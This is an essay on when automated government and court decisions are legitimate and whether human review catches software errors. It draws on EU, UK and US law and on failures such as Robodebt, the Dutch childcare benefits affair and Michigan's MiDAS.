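When software rejects an application, the agency can blame the developer, the developer can blame the data, and the caseworker can say that the computer decided. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software often spreads responsibility until nobody seems to have made the decision. It also cites the hundreds of British postmasters convicted of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of flawed software.

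If a person makes the decision, others can question, overrule, discipline or remove that person. In the Mississippi case, the appeals court could order another judge to take over from Wingate, but it had no comparable power over the AI tool his clerk had used.

But this kind of accountability has limits. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, points out that judges face few formal consequences for AI errors. Fear of blame can also distort their decisions, because they can expect blame for releasing the wrong person but rarely for jailing the wrong person.

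### Doubts about a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. Huq considers four possible grounds for it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's need to reason properly about individuals, and harmful effects on others. Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right, and proposes as a better protection a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Utah's bail system lends some support to this view, because its human judges decided without hearing from the defendant.

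A published and tested formula can be easier to inspect than a judge. Anyone can read the Public Safety Assessment's points, whereas finding one judge's systematic mistakes takes thousands of past cases. Defenders of algorithms also argue that this makes a formula more answerable than a judge, but the duty to explain and answer for a result can only fall on people, such as those who adopted the formula. Kentucky's legislators, for example, chose the generous threshold in the state's bail law, and voters could remove them for it.

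Responsibility for a rule can therefore be separate from responsibility for a case. Legislators and agency heads can answer for a formula's general policy without judging each applicant, but they cannot answer in the same way for the amputee's assessment because they never knew about it. An agency also needs someone who can find out that the rule has produced a wrong result, make an exception and defend it. This person need not decide every case from the beginning, but applicants must be able to reach them.

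Most people seem to prefer human judges, but they also care about procedure. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of imaginary proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer, but hearings and understandable decisions also raised the ratings. An AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human who offered neither. A court that already gives good hearings would probably lose trust by switching to AI, while one that gives none might not. People may feel differently after losing a real case, and a procedure they consider fair can still be unjust.

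### When a score counts as a decision

The European Union has something close to the right that Huq opposes. Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, forbids decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by a law that provides safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

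Governments can use the third exception to automate benefits. Germany's law on administrative procedure, for instance, allows fully automated decisions only where another law permits them and an official would have no discretion. This limit fits Aristotle's concern fairly well, although a rule that leaves no discretion can still produce a bad result.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

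The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that if the score played such a "determining role", calculating it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

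Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, observes that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision in one agency and only advice in another. EU law does not apply to the American studies, but they show how widely the influence of a recommendation can vary. Utah's judges rejected most of the tool's recommendations for release, so the score hardly determined the result. Pennsylvania's parole board almost always followed its interviewers, and a score with that much influence would probably count as a decision. The court did not set a percentage threshold for the cases in between.

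In 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that an explanation must tell people, in terms they can understand, how the organisation used their data to reach the result. A formula alone is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts. Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed new wording as part of a wider package of digital laws. Mondaq, a legal news service, expects negotiations on the package to continue well into 2027.

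### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, helping law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending, and helping judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case.

Human involvement has a different effect here. It can take a decision outside Article 22, but it does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Swiss site datenrecht.ch, in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that human oversight is a duty that comes with being high-risk, so it cannot also be a way out. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and its page on *Essential Services* give examples:

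| | High-risk | Outside the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Drafting a judgment for a judge | Transcribing a hearing |
| Courts | Choosing precedents from the facts and suggesting how they apply | Searching case law by keyword |
| Benefits | Recommending whether to grant unemployment benefit | Choosing which office handles an application |
| Benefits | Answering a caseworker's legal questions about a claim | Answering factual questions, such as the applicant's age |

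Some of the exemptions depend on people behaving as the rules assume. Software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker is exempt because the caseworker must review the relevant information before deciding. If caseworkers read only the summary, an omission from it could decide the claim. The exemption is easier to justify for software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address. Such software might catch a witness the draft left out.

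The oversight duty on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice faults, interpret the output, override a result and "remain aware" of automation bias. Other provisions require the agency to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

These duties mostly concern what overseers are able to do. A caseworker can know about automation bias and still miss a wrong recommendation, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many wrong recommendations overseers catch. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and that requirement has exceptions.

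Courts and benefits offices do not yet have to comply with the high-risk rules. These were due to apply from August 2026, but standards and national supervision were not ready. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits has applied since February 2025.

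### The British change

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. According to Littler, another law firm, the restriction on automated decisions now covers only significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency therefore still needs a specific justification to let software decide a disability claim from medical records, but not to let it refuse a different benefit on income alone.

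In both cases, the applicant keeps the safeguards listed in NI Business Info's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*: information about the decision, a chance to make representations and challenge it, and human intervention. For claims that depend on income, a person may therefore become involved only after the applicant complains. Applicants who do not realise the software made a mistake, or who cannot face a dispute, will never reach that person. Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards for limited reasons, such as national security, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

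Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and a minister may make regulations on what does or does not count. After the Act passed, National Law Review reported that further guidance on the word was still to come.

### Warnings in Wisconsin

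The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to the score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the developer kept its workings secret, that the score described groups instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

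The court upheld the sentence. It reasonably answered the objection to using a defendant's sex by saying that including it can make a score more accurate. In Broward County, scores that left sex out overstated women's risk.

The court also set limits. Judges may consider COMPAS, but may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that:

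- the method is a trade secret;
- the score describes groups, not individuals;
- some studies suggest that it may overrate the risk of minority offenders;
- nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- such tools need regular checking as populations change.

These limits are hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case said later that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and no appeal court can test such a statement. Almost any case file contains an offence and a record that a judge could cite as independent reasons for the sentence. The five warnings do not help much because they do not specify how much less weight a score deserves, so a judge could read them all and treat the score exactly as before.

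### Court policies on language models

More recent court policies deal mainly with language models. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes the policy that the District of Columbia's courts released in July 2025. Under this policy, users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool" and are responsible for whatever they produce with one. But a guide for the courts' support staff permits AI predictions of case outcomes and assessments of the risk of reoffending. The policy and the guide are consistent if a prediction only informs the judge, but it is difficult to know when it does more than that.

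The R Street Institute summarises a National Center for State Courts framework with four levels of risk. The framework rates automated decisions about prison or family relations as unacceptable. Pretrial risk scores and sentencing recommendations are high-risk, and a human must make the final decision. Drafting an opinion is only moderate-risk, but someone must check the draft for accuracy. The EU treats drafting a judgment as high-risk, which seems better because a finished draft may strongly influence a judge.

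UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued guidelines on using AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. Under these, AI should assist judges, not replace them, and people should oversee its use. The guidelines are voluntary, so their effect depends on courts adopting them.

California considered a stronger rule for judges but did not adopt it. In July 2026, the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Legislators then agreed to drop that requirement. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), became law on 30 September and only orders the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard, under which judges should verify AI material and "consider whether to disclose"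 its use.

Lawyers, however, must tell the court when they use generative AI in any document they submit. A party in California may therefore learn that the opposing lawyer used AI but not that the judge did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Los Angeles County's court is already testing an AI clerk for judges.

The law is much stricter with arbitrators than with judges, even though parties can choose their arbitrators but not their judges. It gives judges only a recommendation, but forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, said that an earlier version with the same ban would make the association's AI arbitrator "virtually unusable". The association responds to such concerns by saying that a human edits and signs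 every award the software drafts. The statute leaves unclear whether drafting counts as part of the decision. If it does, this arrangement breaks the new law. If only the final choice counts, the arrangement could continue much as before.

### How much human involvement is enough

These rules leave much open, as a hypothetical benefits office shows. Software recommends whether to grant each claim, and a caseworker confirms or changes the recommendation. The caseworker handles 240 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and changes five of the recommendations.

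| Rule | Likely result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The recommendation may itself be the decision, because the caseworker nearly always follows it | How often is often enough |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | The system is high-risk whatever the caseworker does | How much time and checking oversight requires |
| UK Act | The decision is automated unless the caseworker's involvement is meaningful | What "meaningful" means |
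| A ban on delegation like the D.C. Courts' | The office can argue that the caseworker decides | Whether approving a recommendation amounts to delegating |

The caseworker accepts 98% of the recommendations, but that figure alone does not show whether the review is any good. Suppose the software makes five mistakes that day. A careful caseworker might correct exactly those five, while a careless one who changed five claims at random would most likely correct none and spoil five good decisions. Both would have the same acceptance rate, take the same time and have the power to override the software.

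## When human review is real and when it is a formality

An agency can have a person review decisions for years without learning whether that person catches any mistakes. Benefit systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan issued false or excessive demands to tens or hundreds of thousands of people while human checks were missing or ineffective. Inquiries and lawsuits have since established how each system worked and what the people involved were able to do.

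### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what they earn each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight should get the full payment, even if they had a well-paid job earlier in the year. But the tax office holds only the totals employers report, often for a whole financial year.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government compared these totals with what recipients had reported, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Murphy (2021) sets out the steps in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review. If the result suggested an overpayment, the software sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference with payslips or bank statements,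 the software assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight and issued a debt.

Take an invented woman who is unemployed for 13 fortnights, reports no income and correctly receives the full single rate of A$538.80 each time. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns $1,300 in each of the other 13 fortnights. The income test in YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September*, which gives the rules for unemployment benefit in 2017, ignored the first $104 a fortnight. It reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The software would calculate her debt like this:

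- Her employer reported $16,900 for the year, an average of $650 a fortnight.
- An income of $650 reduces the payment by 0.5 × 150 + 0.6 × 396 = $312.60.
- She received the full payment 13 times, so the overpayment is 13 × 312.60 = $4,063.80.
- A 10% penalty brings the debt to $4,470.18.

She owes nothing. Deanna Amato, whose test case helped end the robodebt scheme, had a similar experience. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes her evidence that she worked full-time for half the year and claimed a student payment only for the other half.

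Averaging could also err in the recipient's favour. A man on the benefit who earned nothing one fortnight and $200 the next should lose $48 in each $200 fortnight. His average is $100, which is below the limit, so the software would find no debt. The method was right only for people with steady earnings. Among recipients with earnings, The Conversation puts the share whose income was stable over the year at under 3% for youth payments and around 5% for unemployment benefit.

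### The check that Robodebt removed

The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview of a later royal commission, describe what changed:

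| | Manual reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | About 20,000, chosen as the highest-risk | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| First step | An officer checked the file and contacted the person | Software sent a letter |
| Who obtained missing pay records | The officer, who could require them from employers | The recipient |
| Use of averaging | Limited, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no acceptable evidence |

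The recipient had become the only human check. Glenn observed that the project shifted complex fact-finding from the department to the individual, who was usually in a worse position to do it. Some reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

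When someone did carry out a real review, it could change the debt substantially. Glenn describes Ms C, who had worked casually for several employers while studying and was told she owed $4,386.09. She asked for a reassessment in early November 2016. Five weeks later, while she was still waiting, a debt collector demanded the full amount. In January an officer reviewed her case by hand and reduced the debt to $507.55.

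Appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the rule. Murphy counts about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The department did not appeal against them. It did what the tribunal ordered for the person who had complained and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The ombudsman's office also failed as a check. Glenn accepted in an April 2017 report that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, and ministers went on citing the report as evidence that the scheme was lawful.

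### Who answered for Robodebt

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The royal commission reported in July 2023 and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission first decided to take no action, but reopened the matter after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026). Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled another department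 during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official in that other department, had intentionally misled the ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal and who later became prime minister. It referred nobody to prosecutors because a criminal court could not hear key admissions made to the commission and the remaining evidence was too weak.

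The government promised in 2020 to refund the robodebt payments it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A first settlement added $112 million, including legal costs. Documents uncovered by the royal commission led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, and the total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion. The scheme had been expected to save money. Claimants can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia expects to complete the fixed payments by March 2027 and to begin the individual ones only in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

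### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks later whether they were entitled to it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that the authority used from 2013 to 2019 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Most applications went through automatically, and those with the highest scores went to an official for review.

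The official did not know why the model had selected a case. Had the official known that the score reflected, say, a mismatch in childcare hours, they could have checked the hours. Knowing only that the model had rated the family as risky, they had to look for anything that might be wrong, and a parent's paperwork nearly always contains some mistake.

Officials also believed they had little room to be proportionate. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority usually reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €10,000 but could not document a €200 payment might have to return the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed generally lost. In *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), a parliamentary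 committee blamed ministers, legislators, officials and the courts.

The model was only part of the problem. Many families came under suspicion because human investigators had targeted their childcare agency, and people also wrote and enforced the all-or-nothing rule. With better software, the same officials would have dealt with different families but still demanded too much from them.

The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, and the data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. They receive at least €30,000 and relief from many debts. Those with larger losses can claim more, and these claims were still being assessed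 in 2025.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread the pay an employer reported evenly over time, in this case quarterly wages over weeks. A person who lost a job mid-quarter could then appear to have been working while claiming benefits.

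According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If no answer arrived within ten days, or if the answers met certain criteria, the system recorded fraud. The claimant then owed the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

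An Australian debt required only an overpayment, but fraud requires intent. MiDAS inferred it from silence.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and published the results in 2017:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The second row suggests that adding a person is not necessarily enough. Staff had taken some part in these cases, and 44% of the findings were still false. Their involvement may not even explain the drop from 85%, since the cases that reached them were probably different to begin with.

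The two rows total about 44,000 false findings. Michigan stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, reassigned the agency's director in 2017 and repaid about $21 million. Claimants who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also wanted damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to sue the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

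Amsterdam had the Dutch affair in mind when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from design to cancellation. The city left nationality out of the model and used a method that could show which of 15 factors had raised a score. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which objected to the whole idea.

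An early version of the model wrongly selected applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the gap shrank in tests. The city then tried the model on incoming applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly selected Dutch nationals and women more often. It was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating, and the city dropped it.

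The correction made through the training data had therefore not lasted in use, and only a live trial could reveal that. Amsterdam had also decided in advance what the model would have to achieve. In Australia, by contrast, the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016 without properly evaluating its pilots, according to Tasmanian Times.

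Smart Check is only a partial success for open testing. The city spent several hundred thousand euros on a tool it never adopted, and its caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate by methods that may also be biased.

### Oversight as a reason to adopt a poor tool

The European and British rules on automated decisions assume that a person can catch a tool's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that make this assumption and argued that it is mostly false. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and neither training nor explanations have reliably made them better at it.

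If Green is right, requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that cannot defend a tool on its merits can still adopt it by promising that an official will have the last word. When the tool fails, the agency can blame the official. Green would instead require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The agency would then need approval from a public body.

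The Michigan figures support Green's doubts, but other evidence shows that human review can sometimes work. Child protection screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that were wrong, and teams in Colorado made better choices with a score than without one. These findings are compatible with Green's proposal, because in both places somebody measured what the staff did. The proposal's main drawback is that it would delay useful tools along with bad ones, while the unaided officials they might replace have never had to pass such a test.

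In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked Dutch participants to make a decision about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In three studies, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert, which complicates the usual picture of officials who defer to computers.

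The second study, with 904 participants, found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to accept a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, regardless of who or what had made it. A person with this tendency could turn unbiased scores into biased decisions while appearing to exercise independent judgement.

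The third study repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare affair, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also never have been as prone to the pattern, or the earlier result may have been partly chance. The experiments do not establish how officials behave on an ordinary day with a real caseload.

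### The person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after a disaster, the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude had minutes to understand the problem. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

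It is fair to hold someone accountable for a decision only if they could have changed the result. A caseworker with two minutes for each claim is formally accountable for every error the software makes, but has no real chance to prevent most of them. This is a problem for the argument that a named person should answer for each decision.

In Australia and Michigan, the claimant was the person closest to the failure. Both systems treated a missing reply as evidence against the claimant, and both made the false debt look like the result of the claimant's own carelessness or dishonesty. Responsibility shifted to those higher up only after years of litigation and inquiry.

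### What a reviewer needs

Meehl's warning about overrides applies to reviewers too, because changing correct recommendations can cancel out the benefit of fixing wrong ones. Say the software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. If a reviewer corrects 12 of them but also changes 2% of the 980 correct recommendations, the review removes 12 errors and adds about 20, so the office would have done better without it. When mistakes are rare, a reviewer needs a specific reason to think a recommendation is wrong before changing it.

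Finding such a reason takes time, and it takes information that the software did not have. The Australian officer who cut Ms C's debt by 88% had her payslips. A Dutch official given an unexplained score had much less information. Rereading the data the software used will reveal an error in the calculation, but not a false assumption, such as that earnings were steady.

A reviewer who finds a mistake must also have the power to correct it without suffering for it. Dutch officials could see that a family had made a small error and still believe that the law obliged them to reclaim everything. In Poland's job centres, software introduced in 2014 sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. Among the reasons were lack of time,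 fear of their supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. An agency discourages staff from correcting the software if it asks for a written justification only when they disagree with it, or if it counts disagreements against them.

To check whether human review works, the agency has to record each time staff override the software and find out whether they were right. This is easier for benefits decisions than for bail decisions, because a payslip can often show what a person earned. The agency should also examine a random sample of the recommendations that staff accepted, because when staff miss an error, there is no override to study.

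Planting mistakes would show more quickly whether a caseworker is really checking recommendations. Airports test security staff this way, by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they are watching. Suppose a benefits office added 50 wrong recommendations to a caseworker's queue over several weeks and withdrew them before they took effect. A careful caseworker might catch 40, while a careless one who changes 2% of claims at random would catch about one.

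The last safeguard is an appeal that stops the decision from taking effect. Ms C had asked for a reassessment, but the demand for payment arrived first. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency should not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless a law expressly allows it. It also recommended a clear route to review, publication of the rules behind automated decisions and a body with power to audit them. An auditor who had read all 29 tribunal decisions could have stopped the averaging, whereas suspending a debt protects only the person disputing it.

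However, appeals cannot replace the earlier conditions. They work only if people know about the decision, understand it and feel able to challenge it, and many people in these three systems did not.

### Ways to arrange the review

An agency can ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar arrangements with 199 people in a task about the nutritional content of meals (*To Trust or to Think*). People working under these arrangements accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the arrangements less.

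Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to this design in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's became attached to their own answer and were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Whether this does more good than harm depends on whether the person or the tool is usually better. Neither experiment involved officials deciding about people.

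Another arrangement sends a case to a second reviewer when the first reviewer and the score disagree. If each is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases and be wrong together in 1%. A second reviewer who settles 90% of the disagreements correctly would reduce the total error from 10% to 2.8% while rereading fewer than one case in five. The calculation fails if the first reviewer has already seen the score and gone along with it, because few disagreements will remain. It also fails if both rely on the same misleading record.

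The largest test comes from breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covered more than 460,000 women in Germany. When a radiologist called a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. These prompts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and did not recall more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve closing a high-risk case is similar to this design, but researchers have not tested the rule separately from the score.

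A third option is to let software approve claims but never refuse them. A wrong approval costs the agency money that it may be able to recover, whereas a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to afford food or rent. American states work roughly this way when they renew Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They must try to renew a person's cover using data they already hold, but they cannot use those data to end it without first asking the person for information.

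People whom the software does not approve still have to go through the slower process, and some who qualify lose their cover. In 2023 the federal government found that systems in about 30 states had judged whole households at once instead of each member. Children who qualified missed out on automatic renewal, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, had wrongly lost cover. The Dutch childcare model also approved the easy cases and left the rest to officials, and the families left to officials were the ones harmed. Automating only the favourable decisions therefore helps little if the human review of the rest is bad.

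Good evidence from medicine supports lighter review of low-risk cases, as long as a person still sees each one. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software sent most of the low-risk scans to a single radiologist, which cut the reading work by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. No comparable trial has tested automatic approval of benefits. The closest study is Rambachan's New York simulation, in which an algorithm took over the clearest bail cases, but it automated detention as well as release.

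An agency can also begin with full review and loosen it in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that Utah began in October 2026. An AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams and gels from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

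The number of cases reviewed limits what each stage can establish. If the AI made a serious mistake in 3% of cases, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean record over 500 patients would rule out rates above roughly 0.6% with about 95% confidence, provided the physician notices every mistake. That may be enough for a cream that can irritate the skin. It would be much too weak for a system that stops benefits for hundreds of thousands of people, because 0.6% would be thousands of families and a weekly sample like the physician's might include none of them.

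The pilot is too recent to show whether staged review works. Its stages depend on how many patients the system has treated, and a reviewer who has approved 100 prescriptions in a row may be paying less attention by the end. Tying each stage to the errors found, including planted ones, would give a better reason to loosen the review and show clearly when to tighten it again.
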